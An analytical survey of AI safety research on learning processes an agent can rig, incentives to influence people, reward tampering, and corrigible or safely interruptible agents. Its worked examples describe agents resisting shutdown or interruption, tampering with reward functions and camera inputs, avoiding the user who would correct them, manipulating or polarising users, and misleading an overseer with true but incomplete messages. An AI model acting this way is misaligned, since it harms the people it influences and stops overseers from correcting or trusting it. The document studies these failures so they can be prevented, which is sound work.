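We couldn't tell these two stories apart by watching the agent play any number of games, because each game shows how the coin lands after only one of the two actions. In another possible story, the swap delays the toss slightly, which makes the result unrelated to what it would have been without the swap. Then there are four equally likely worlds, one for each pair of results. In two of them the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, so the process is influenceable again. Whether the process counts as influenceable therefore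 depends on which causal story we tell, even though the behaviour is the same in all of them.

The two stories have different consequences when the agent gets new information. Armstrong drew this test from the ghost example in his 2021 post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. Suppose the agent gets a reliable tip before the toss. If the coin is ordinary, the tip might be that it will land heads, and the agent can then pick its goal by deciding whether to swap. If the worlds are X and Y, the tip might be that this is world X, and the agent's goal is then a white win whatever it does. Anyone who knows something about coins and computers can also judge which story is more plausible.

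But this only helps us decide which label is correct. After either tip, the agent still does best to swap and lose on purpose.

### When the prior is wrong

In the chess example, changing the prior changed the label. The prior can also be false. Holtman points out that if an agent clearly can influence its reward function, a prior that excludes this must contain some strange assumptions about the world. He suspects these assumptions could make the agent unsafe or very inefficient. He says he tried to construct a toy example, but none of his attempts made things clearer to him.

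A teacher might tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The agent is certain that the teacher has already decided between two jobs, so it thinks its wording makes no difference. It picks the shortest question, "Banker?", and the teacher says yes. This process is uninfluenceable under the agent's prior. The agent isn't trying to steer the answer, since it doesn't believe it can, but its wording has determined its goal. This is like the grid agent that wrongly believes the parents agree and asks the father because he is closer.

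Holtman thinks it is more natural to look first for useful constraints on the actual environment, and to build them into the agent's beliefs only as a backup. In the envelope example, that means having somebody seal the envelope, rather than only giving the agent the belief that somebody sealed it an hour ago. Although the belief is enough for the proof, the teacher needs the envelope to actually be sealed.

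*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes between a model as a theory and a model as a specification. Suppose that in our model of a game, a player rolls two dice and adds the numbers. We then see the player roll two ones and write down 12. The model is false if it was a theory about the game, but if it was a specification, the player has made a mistake.

Armstrong and colleagues' proofs require only that the agent's theory of its situation be a causal graph with no path from its policy to its reward function. People who hear that a system is uninfluenceable will probably assume that the graph is a specification somebody has checked.

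The same issue came up in an exchange between Armstrong and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, about assistance games. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows, and the AI has to infer it from what the person does. Shah argued that an AI with the best policy for such a game can't be rigging its learning, because the reward function is fixed from the start and the AI updates its beliefs about it by Bayes' rule.

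Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a fixed reward function can still lead to behaviour that looks just like rigging. Suppose an AI knows that an operation would help a patient but is not allowed to operate without consent. A legitimate reward function could favour operating if the patient consents and not operating otherwise. The AI would then have a reason to talk the patient into consenting, and somebody would have to define which methods of persuasion are acceptable.

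In his other, more disturbing example, an AI learns that a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would say yes if given heroin first and asked afterwards. The AI in an assistance game assumes that people know their own reward function and are trying to communicate it, so it looks for a single function that explains both answers. One such function gives heroin a low reward if the AI asks first and a high reward if the AI forces it on the person first. If the AI finds this function plausible and forcing heroin scores higher than asking first, its best plan is to force heroin on the person. It can reach this plan by following Bayes' rule throughout, without any part of it deceiving another.

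We can't fix this by telling the AI never to change anyone's tastes. Armstrong thinks it is fine for an AI to argue mildly that someone should try strawberries, even if it correctly predicts that they will come to love them. A very powerful AI might treat arguing and forcing as nearly the same, so its designers have to build the distinction into its assumptions about what counts as evidence of a preference.

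Shah agreed with most of this, and Armstrong had misunderstood him. Shah had only meant that an AI with an optimal policy won't rig its learning "relative to the assistance game's prior". If the prior or the update rule is bad, he wrote, "you're in trouble", but he saw no reason to expect rigging in particular. Armstrong accepted that there is no rigging if the prior is about things the AI can't influence, but added that many processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI might start at 50-50 between cake and death and update on whatever its programmer says, which is an entirely riggable process.

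I think Shah's narrower claim is correct and compatible with all of Armstrong's worries. The AI in the heroin example didn't rig anything, but that doesn't make the person any better off.

### Who says the mother is right?

In the grid experiments, the counterfactual agent's true score is at least as high as the standard agent's in every case. But Armstrong and colleagues stipulate that the mother is right, so they score the counterfactual agent by the same rule it follows. Its scores therefore aren't good evidence that uninfluenceable learning gives people what they want.

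The grid is small enough to work out what would happen if the father were right instead. Take the case where all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The standard agent obeys the father, and the counterfactual agent obeys the mother. When the parents disagree, the counterfactual agent now spends five moves fetching the wrong object and scores −0.5. When they agree, it scores 9.5 or 0.5, depending on the job. Its average is

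¼ × 9.5 + ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.25

| Whose answer is correct | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's (as in the paper) | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The father's | 5.2 | 2.25 |

The ranking reverses, even though neither agent has changed its behaviour and the counterfactual agent's process is still uninfluenceable. If both parents were wrong about what would suit the child, reliably obeying either of them would not help.

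Some of the results don't depend on this choice. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking and takes the money, which is wrong by either parent's standard. So the experiments show that riggable learning can go badly wrong, but they can't show that the counterfactual process serves the person, because the researchers assumed it was correct.

### Giving the teacher a separate place in the model

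Holtman speculates that adding further constraints to the definition could repair it. He thinks this needs a model that separates the teacher's state of mind, or at least some of its effects, from the rest of the environment. Armstrong and colleagues' model uses a single symbol, μ, for the teacher, the room and the drug. Without a separate symbol for the teacher's mind, there is no way to write the condition that an agent shouldn't gain by altering that mind.

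Carroll and colleagues' model has such a symbol. It uses s for the state of the world and θ for whatever determines the person's current reward function, which can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The transition rule is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the person's next θ can depend on the agent's action a. This lets us compare how two actions would affect the person, but it doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the worse one.

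The constraint would also have to be fairly subtle. Honest work presumably makes the teacher smile by pleasing them, so it works through the teacher's mind, as the drug does. If we blocked every route to the score through the teacher's mind, the agent would get nothing for the 3 honest smiles either.

Holtman points to the causal models of Everitt and colleagues and to his own work as places to start. In Holtman's designs, the agent plans its action in an imaginary world that deliberately differs from the real one, then performs the same action in the real world. In one design, people can keep improving the agent's reward function through a terminal. They can still be manipulated, but the design is meant to suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate them. Similarly, another reader of Armstrong's post thought that a learning process that can't be manipulated sounded like a good goal, but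 that something that doesn't want to manipulate it sounded "better/more fundamental".

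## Having no incentive to influence people

Proving that a system doesn't "want" to manipulate people requires a definition of "want." One family of definitions is based on whether the system gains from influencing them. Under these definitions, a system has no incentive to influence a person if it would score the same with its effect on that person undone and everything else it did left in place.

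### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes (squares) are the agent's choices, utility nodes (diamonds) are the numbers it tries to maximise, and chance nodes (circles) are everything else. Arrows have their usual causal meaning, except that an arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses.

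*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used these diagrams to define "intervention incentives", and applied them to a question-answering system that might change the world through its answers. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) found that this definition overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) then gave the instrumental control incentive, the version that later papers build on.

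The main example is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, without polarising users to make their clicks easier to predict. In the diagram, one path runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks.

Some invented numbers show how the definition works. Mild posts leave the user moderate, and polarising posts make the user heated. The expected clicks are:

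| | Moderate user | Heated user |
|---|---|---|
| Mild posts | 4 | 3 |
| Polarising posts | 3 | 8 |

The system can get 4 clicks by showing mild posts (top left) or 8 by showing polarising ones (bottom right), so it polarises the user. If it showed the same polarising posts but the user's opinions stayed as the mild posts would have left them, it would get only 3 clicks. The system was therefore using the user's opinions to get clicks.

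In general, let U be the agent's total utility, X the variable in question, and pa whatever the agent observes before choosing. X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some decision d. On the left, the agent's actual decision affects everything except X, and X behaves as if the decision had been d.

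The graphical test is much simpler. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. A path guarantees only that some choice of numbers would produce it, and the actual numbers may not. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn, in their work on reward tampering, that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but not that it is present.

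The path has to start at the system's decision. The system would gain from choosing the user's original opinions, since they also affect the clicks, but it can't, so it has no incentive to control them. It can, however, influence the user's later opinions. Likewise, the agent in Holtman's smiling example can influence the teacher's mood, and it has an instrumental control incentive even though its learning process is uninfluenceable.

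### From actual clicks to predicted clicks

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues train a separate model of the user's preferences in advance and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward.

The model predicts how a moderate user would respond. With the numbers above, mild posts earn 4 and polarising posts earn 3, so the recommender shows mild posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it recommends things the user would like.

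The repair works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. The diagram doesn't show this condition. One way to meet it is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it alone.

Suppose the designers instead train the model on ordinary browsing records, in which many people saw a run of polarising posts, became heated, and clicked a lot. The model learns to predict 8 clicks for such a run, so the recommender shows those posts. The real user's opinions still have no effect on the reward, so the system still has no instrumental control incentive on them, but it polarises the user exactly as it did before the repair.

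### An incentive without influence, and influence without an incentive

A recommender with an accurate model can still change the user's opinions. If we change one number in the table, so that a moderate user clicks 5 times on polarising posts instead of 3, the accurate model predicts 5 clicks for polarising posts and 4 for mild ones. The recommender shows the polarising posts because the moderate user already finds them more interesting, and the user becomes heated as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition leaves out such side effects, even when every optimal policy has them.

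The definition can also raise a false alarm. If the system is again rewarded for actual clicks, but a moderate user now clicks 10 times on mild posts, the best policy is to show mild posts and leave the user moderate. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, which it satisfies by leaving them alone, because clicks on the mild posts would fall from 10 to 3 if the user became heated.

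Ties cause a further problem. Suppose mild posts get 8 clicks from any user, and polarising posts still get 8 from a heated one. Both choices are optimal, and the mild one doesn't depend on the user's opinions. Under the definition, an incentive exists only if the inequality holds for every optimal policy, so there is none here. The system may still pick the polarising posts.

A real system may also fail to find the best policy. Everitt and colleagues expect these goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. The graphical test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so it treats a path worth a thousandth of a click the same as one worth a thousand clicks.

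"No incentive to influence" therefore describes why an optimal system acts as it does, but a user would probably take it as a claim about what will happen to their opinions.

### When is it enough to remove the incentive?

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) state the missing condition in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't easily specify a reward for it. For example, there may be no acceptable ranking of people's political beliefs, or the law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a market price. It is manipulable if deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm.

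Removing the system's incentive makes it safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can show that something is unstable, but nobody knows a general way to prove that it is stable.

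Their method for removing the incentive, called a path-specific objective, requires the designer to choose a default action. The system evaluates any other action by its effects on everything except the delicate part, which is held at the values it would have had under the default. In the recommender example, if mild posts are the default, polarising posts earn only what they would get from a moderate user.

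The method needs an estimate of how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one: simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate part changes by itself, or hold it at its present value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the system is evaluating.

They first test this on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. The agent can push the person into the river to clear the path. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10 points. The agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its options as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way.

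If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the shorter route. In one version, the agent makes a random move a tenth of the time and sometimes barges the person by accident, then goes straight on to the ice-cream. Nothing in the objective makes it help the person out. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases, and it raises the score on a corrected reward that subtracts 11 points for barging. Under that reward, the accident-prone agent averages 0.9 points and the ordinary agent gets −1.

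Their second test simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate but let the system influence loyalty, because a site may reasonably earn loyalty through good service. They ran the simulation 100 times.

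All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. Preferences also drift faster when users see the same topic repeatedly, so a recommender that accurately predicts what each user likes speeds up the drift by showing them more of the same topics.

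This is good evidence that removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence, since the researchers removed the incentive and measured how much influence remained. It can't show how large the remaining influence would be on real people, because the researchers chose the rule by which preferences change. They also had no correct answer to compare with because, as they admit, designers don't really know how users' preferences ought to behave.

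The method has other limits outside a simulation. Experiments cannot establish these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without extra assumptions. Designers also need a causal graph, a way to observe beliefs, and a moral judgement about which parts of a person's life count as delicate.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals, including Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual repair and the frozen click model, work in a similar way. Each evaluates the agent's actions as if they couldn't affect some sensitive quantity. Each therefore also depends on that quantity being stable, which the earlier papers did not mention.

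### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues use the same diagrams to find remedies for both kinds of reward tampering. They illustrate the two problems on a grid where the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area.

In the first version, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent flip the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent tampers with the reward function by setting both values to +1, then collects everything.

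In the second version, the reward function is correct but relies on the agent's camera. Stepping on a certain square sticks a fake diamond onto part of the camera's view. The agent tampers with the reward function's inputs by covering the view with fake diamonds, then walks to the goal area, where the reward function counts them correctly.

One remedy for reward function tampering is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function. But after a rewrite, it will act on the new function. If the agent takes this into account when planning, it will try to preserve its current function. If it instead plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to protect or change the function.

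The other remedy is uninfluenceable learning. The agent can either treat the user's true reward function as a hidden fact and learn about it from what the user does, or use the counterfactual repair with a safe policy as the default. Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning as having the same expected output whatever the agent does, but that is a weaker property, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggability.

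The remedies for input tampering change what the reward function receives. The reward function can use the whole history of actions and observations, including the agent sticking on the fake diamonds, or it can use the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that has to predict what it will see after the fakes come off has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds.

| Remedy | Protects | Main assumptions | Result on the grid |
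|---|---|---|---|
| Use the present function and plan for later changes | Function | The function is private, uninformative and state-based | Avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks |
| Use the present function and ignore later changes | Function | The function is private and state-based | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Learn the user's true function directly | Function | The user's data is private, uninformative about how the world changes, and has no direct effect on reward; the agent interprets it correctly | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
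| Use the function a safe policy would have led to | Function | The function is private, uninformative and state-based; the agent can predict what the user would have done | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |
| Reward the whole history | Inputs | Some fixed policy reliably does the task | Earns reward only for the correct moves |
| Reward the agent's beliefs | Inputs | The reward function can interpret the beliefs; observations reveal progress | Suitable rewards exist for collecting real diamonds |

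"Private" means that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. "Uninformative" means that the function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction. "State-based" means that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent currently has.

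The result in the first row of the table sounds safe but is misleading. The agent has no incentive to tamper except to preserve its function, but the function is wrong and the agent avoids the person who would correct it. The two learning remedies instead leave the agent with an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

The history-based remedy is secure mostly because it requires so little of the agent. On the grid, its reward function could reward one step up, one step right and then stopping, but anyone who could write that function could program the moves directly. Basing rewards on beliefs is more practical, and designers can combine it with a remedy for function tampering. Under the assumptions, neither kind of tampering then helps the agent get more reward. But if the reward function is bad, the agent will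 still pursue what it rewards.

### Preferences that depend on what the system does

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the person's current way of judging things (θ) can depend on the system's last action, which allows a broader definition of influence. They define θ's natural evolution as the course it takes when the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it gives θ a different probability distribution over time than natural evolution does. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

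This definition counts side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for behaving randomly. It gains nothing from changing the person, so it has no instrumental control incentive. But if its random behaviour changes the person's preferences, it has an incentive for influence under their definition. The definition also gives the more natural answer in both awkward cases of the recommender example. With mild posts as the default, the system that makes the user heated as a side effect has an incentive for influence, and the one that leaves the user moderate does not.

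The definition needs a default, but it isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means for a website that has to show something. The definition also counts good influence, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The paper also has its own definition of "uninfluenceable", which applies to the person, whereas Armstrong and colleagues apply the word to the system's learning process. A person's reward function is uninfluenceable if it follows its natural evolution under every policy. By this definition, Holtman's teacher is influenceable if the drug changes how they judge things.

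Carroll and colleagues tested their eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, or "notions of alignment", on several cases. Besides Bob and his conspiracy theories, these include:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if the system encourages him to become one, he will hate it. They adapted him from the philosopher Derek Parfit.
- A user enjoys clickbait at first, but it makes them lose trust in the site's recommendations.
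- Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once nudged, she has more energy and is glad of it.

The table shows the best policy under each notion when Bob starts unconverted and Diana starts tired. Where several policies tie, it shows the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Convert Bob or nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? | Show clickbait? |
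|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Initial | The person at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | No | No | No |
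| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Yes, while the user trusts the site |
| Privileged | Whichever version of the person the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | No | No | No |

The "initial" row applies to the recommender that maximises predicted clicks, because a frozen model of the user lets the initial user judge everything. This recommender gains nothing by changing the user's judgement, yet it shows clickbait indefinitely because the initial user would have clicked on it. The same objective makes Derek a poet because the ambitious Derek would have approved, and keeps him one although he now rates every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues accept that this objective removes the direct incentive to influence people. It still leads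 to influence, because the outcome that the initial judgement rates highest also changes that judgement.

Two notions rule out the influence in every column of the table. One forbids all influence, and the other (ParetoUD) allows it only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Both protect Bob and Derek, but they also prevent the system from influencing Diana to get off the couch.

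Bob and Diana share a column because their cases are mathematically identical, though their stories differ. Any rule that uses only the mathematics must treat them alike, so it can't both avoid converting anyone to conspiracy theories and give Diana her nudge. A designer could add detail to the model until the two cases differ mathematically, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for every kind of influence a general system might have.

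Designers also cannot avoid the choice by limiting how far ahead the system plans. A short horizon rules out slow forms of manipulation and can make others, such as converting Bob, not worth the effort. But clickbait brings its benefit first and loses trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead mostly avoids it.

These are small invented examples, and their results depend on the numbers chosen. They work well as counterexamples, since one case is enough to show that a notion permits bad influence, but they don't show how often real systems would face such a choice.

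### Measuring the influence itself

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents, some of which had a hidden incentive to promote harmful options. People who talked to these agents came to rate the best options lower and the harmful ones higher. They rated the manipulative agents much like the others, so asking users whether they trust a system would be a poor test for manipulation. The experiment shows that an incentive can lead to influence, but not that removing the incentive eliminates the influence.

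*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests whether optimising replies for a preference model's scores favours "disempowering" ones, such as simply making a value judgement for a user who should perhaps make it themselves. AI companies train assistants with preference models, which score replies according to what people are likely to prefer. The researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Generating more replies optimises harder for whatever the model rewards.

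Users sometimes rated such replies favourably, but a standard preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no strong preference for them. That is mildly reassuring about one incentive in one kind of training. The researchers caution that standard training may not be enough to reduce the risk if preference data mostly records how satisfied people are at the time. They tested an ordinary training signal, so the result doesn't show how much influence would remain in a system designed to have no incentive for it.

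Designers can also limit the influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a constraint called "bounded influence", which compares how a person's preferences would develop under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. It caps both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step. If nobody can observe the preferences, the comparison can use the choices people would make in a fixed situation. A tight enough cap would rule out the polarising posts that a moderate user already finds interesting, whether or not the recommender gains from the change in opinion. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

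## Corrigible and safely interruptible agents

People also need to be able to correct AI systems, above all by switching them off or changing goals that turn out to be wrong. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts such correction. The term has no single formal definition. Some definitions apply to an agent, some to a goal, and some to an agent and a person together.

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats safe interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. If people interrupt an agent, it must not learn to avoid later interruptions.

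### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. A trip then earns only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes, so the robot learns to stay indoors. This result is unintended, and it happens because the robot treats the person's interventions as part of the task.

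Their remedy is for an interruption to change the agent's behaviour instead of its surroundings. After somebody presses the button, the agent temporarily follows another policy, such as "stop moving", as though it had chosen to. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, the probability of action a after history h is

P(a | h) = θₜ I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) × π(a | h)

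I(h) is 1 if the history calls for an interruption, for example because the operator has sent a signal, and 0 if it doesn't. It can also take values in between. θₜ is a cap that rises towards 1 over time, which leaves the agent some room to explore.

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a schedule of caps under which π eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The comparison starts from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches. The agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The definition only concerns the long run, so interruptions may still bias the agent for any finite length of time.

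A small example from the paper shows why an agent might avoid being interrupted. In state 1, the agent can stay put for 0.9 points or move to state 2 for 1 point. In state 2, it can earn 1 point again unless somebody interrupts it, in which case it gets nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, the best plan is to keep collecting 1 point, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time in state 2, that plan is worth at most 1.75, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. An agent that correctly accounts for interruptions therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it.

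Whether an agent falls into this trap depends on its learning rule. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of the last action towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ is the discount factor, here ½. Sarsa, a closely related rule, uses the value of the next action the agent really takes. If somebody interrupts the agent in state 2, Q-learning still credits that state with the best action available there. Moving to state 2 looks worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, and staying put for one step looks worth 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9, so the agent moves. Sarsa includes the interruption in its estimate and learns to keep away. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by making it learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

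In "safely interruptible", "safely" refers to how interruptions affect the agent's learning. The definition allows any interruption policy, including a dangerous one, and the paper assumes that the designers already have a correct reward function for the task.

The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent shutdown breaks this assumption because nothing leads back from it. So does permanently wrecking the button. (A separate theorem covers an ideal, uncomputable agent in a much wider class of environments, but only guarantees good performance on average over time.)

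In practice, the cap also lets the agent ignore some presses of the button. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I describe how likely the agent is to respond once somebody has pressed the button, not how likely a person is to press it. One schedule they prove sufficient is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the cap after a million steps is about 0.93, so the agent could ignore about 7% of presses. A smaller c lowers this percentage but also reduces exploration.

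The model leaves out the pressing of the button, so the definition doesn't require the agent to leave the button alone. An agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to break the button, but also no reason to spare it if it is in the way. The agent's indifference also depends on how it is interrupted. If a person cuts the power or picks the robot up, the loss comes from the environment, and even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid such interruptions. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the approach works only if the model's states include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals.

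### The off-switch test of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this difference between learning rules in a simulated warehouse corridor. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step. On the way it has to cross a tile that interrupts it half the time, holding it in place until the run ends at step 100. Pressing a button disables the tile but makes the walk a little longer. An agent that only maximises reward should press the button. The researchers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they used a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only runs without an interruption.

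"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two agents, each trained for a million steps. A2C, like Sarsa, learns the value of its own behaviour, including the effect of interruptions, and it learned to press the button that disables them. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted.

Rainbow only did this after a small change to its code. When the agent chose "left" on the interruption tile, the mechanism replaced that action with "up", and Rainbow had to record "up". The theorem is about an algorithm, but here its prediction depended on which of the two actions the program recorded.

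The agents were tiny, and the test is now mostly of historical interest. Leike and colleagues call their hidden score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

### Five requirements

The term "corrigible" comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, who set out what they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their requirements roughly as follows:

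- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
- Any agents it builds also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Each of these is easy to meet alone, but they conflict with each other. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task. If it gets 4 points for being shut down, it gains 6 by disabling the shutdown button. If it gets 15, it gains 5 by getting somebody to press the button. The agent has no preference only if the compensation for a shutdown is exactly 10, and that amount has to be adjusted whenever the number of points the agent can expect from continuing changes. Orseau and Armstrong report that Soares and colleagues used compensation of this kind to make a large class of agents indifferent to a later change in their goals.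 But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button or to mention that it is broken.

The second requirement can be read as a rule about the agent's incentives or about its effects. Nayebi gives it the heading "No shutdown-prevention incentives", but the sentence that follows forbids the agent from stopping people. A cleaning robot might cut the shutdown button's cable because the cable is in its way. Nobody could then shut it down, even though it had no incentive to prevent a shutdown. Like the recommender that polarises its users as a side effect, this robot satisfies a definition based on incentives but not one based on effects.

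### Paying an assistant to wait

Much of the formal work on these requirements uses the off-switch game. In the original version, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an AI's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose its planned action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −6 to the person, and the person knows which. Acting immediately and switching itself off both have an expected value of 0. Waiting for permission has an expected value of 3, because the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so the AI waits.

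Hudson points out that this works only if the AI is already trying to maximise the person's utility, which is a difficult open problem. The result also weakens when the AI and the person each see only part of the situation. Nayebi cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information can reduce the AI's incentive to wait.

Nayebi keeps the game but changes the AI's reason for waiting. In each round, there is a true state of the world that neither the assistant nor the person sees directly. Each makes some observations, and the assistant may send messages. It then acts without permission (which disables the off switch), waits for an answer, or switches itself off. If it waits, the person answers "on" or "off". The assistant scores the round in five parts:

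| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing, less if that probability changes in either direction |
| Truth | +1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false |
| Caution | 0 if a chosen list of other quantities stays as it would have been, down to −1 if they change |
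| Task | The value of the outcome, between −B and B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the parts. The weights, α₁ to α₅, fall from the top of the table to the bottom and have to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c) α₅

where c is the size of the mildest caution penalty above zero. These gaps are meant to turn the sum into a strict ranking, so that no gain in a lower part can pay for a breach of a higher one.

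If B = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The assistant loses 68 points if it acts without permission, since deference goes from +34 to −34, and it can gain at most 67 (44 for truth, 21 for caution and 2 for the task). If it lies, it loses 44 points and can gain at most 23. Even for the mildest breach of caution it loses 2.1 points, and it can gain at most 2 from the task.

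By Theorem 1, with weights like these, every optimal policy waits for permission, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and keeps the caution penalty as small as possible. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The assistant's deference no longer depends on its own uncertainty, or on the person being well informed or rational.

The conclusion is fairly close to the assumptions. The assistant waits because waiting earns it more than any other action. It then shuts down because, under the rules of the game, the assistant is off if the person answers "off". In a real system somebody has to build that rule, and readers would want the proof to establish that the assistant shuts down when asked, not assume it. The requirement about new agents holds for a similar reason, since Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits all five parts.

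### True messages that mislead

The truth part compares each message with the true state of the world, which neither player can see. The proof assumes this comparison is available. To train a real assistant this way, designers would need some judge of what is true, and the assistant would learn to satisfy that judge.

Even with a perfect judge, an assistant could get full marks for deference and truth while misleading the person overseeing it. Suppose the designers mistakenly make an office assistant's task score rise with every software subscription the office buys. The assistant proposes a subscription and waits for permission. It truthfully tells the manager that the first month is free, but doesn't mention that each later month costs £900. The manager answers "on". The assistant gets full marks for deference because it waited, and for truth because its one message was true. Under the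 formula, it would also have got full marks for truth if it had sent no messages.

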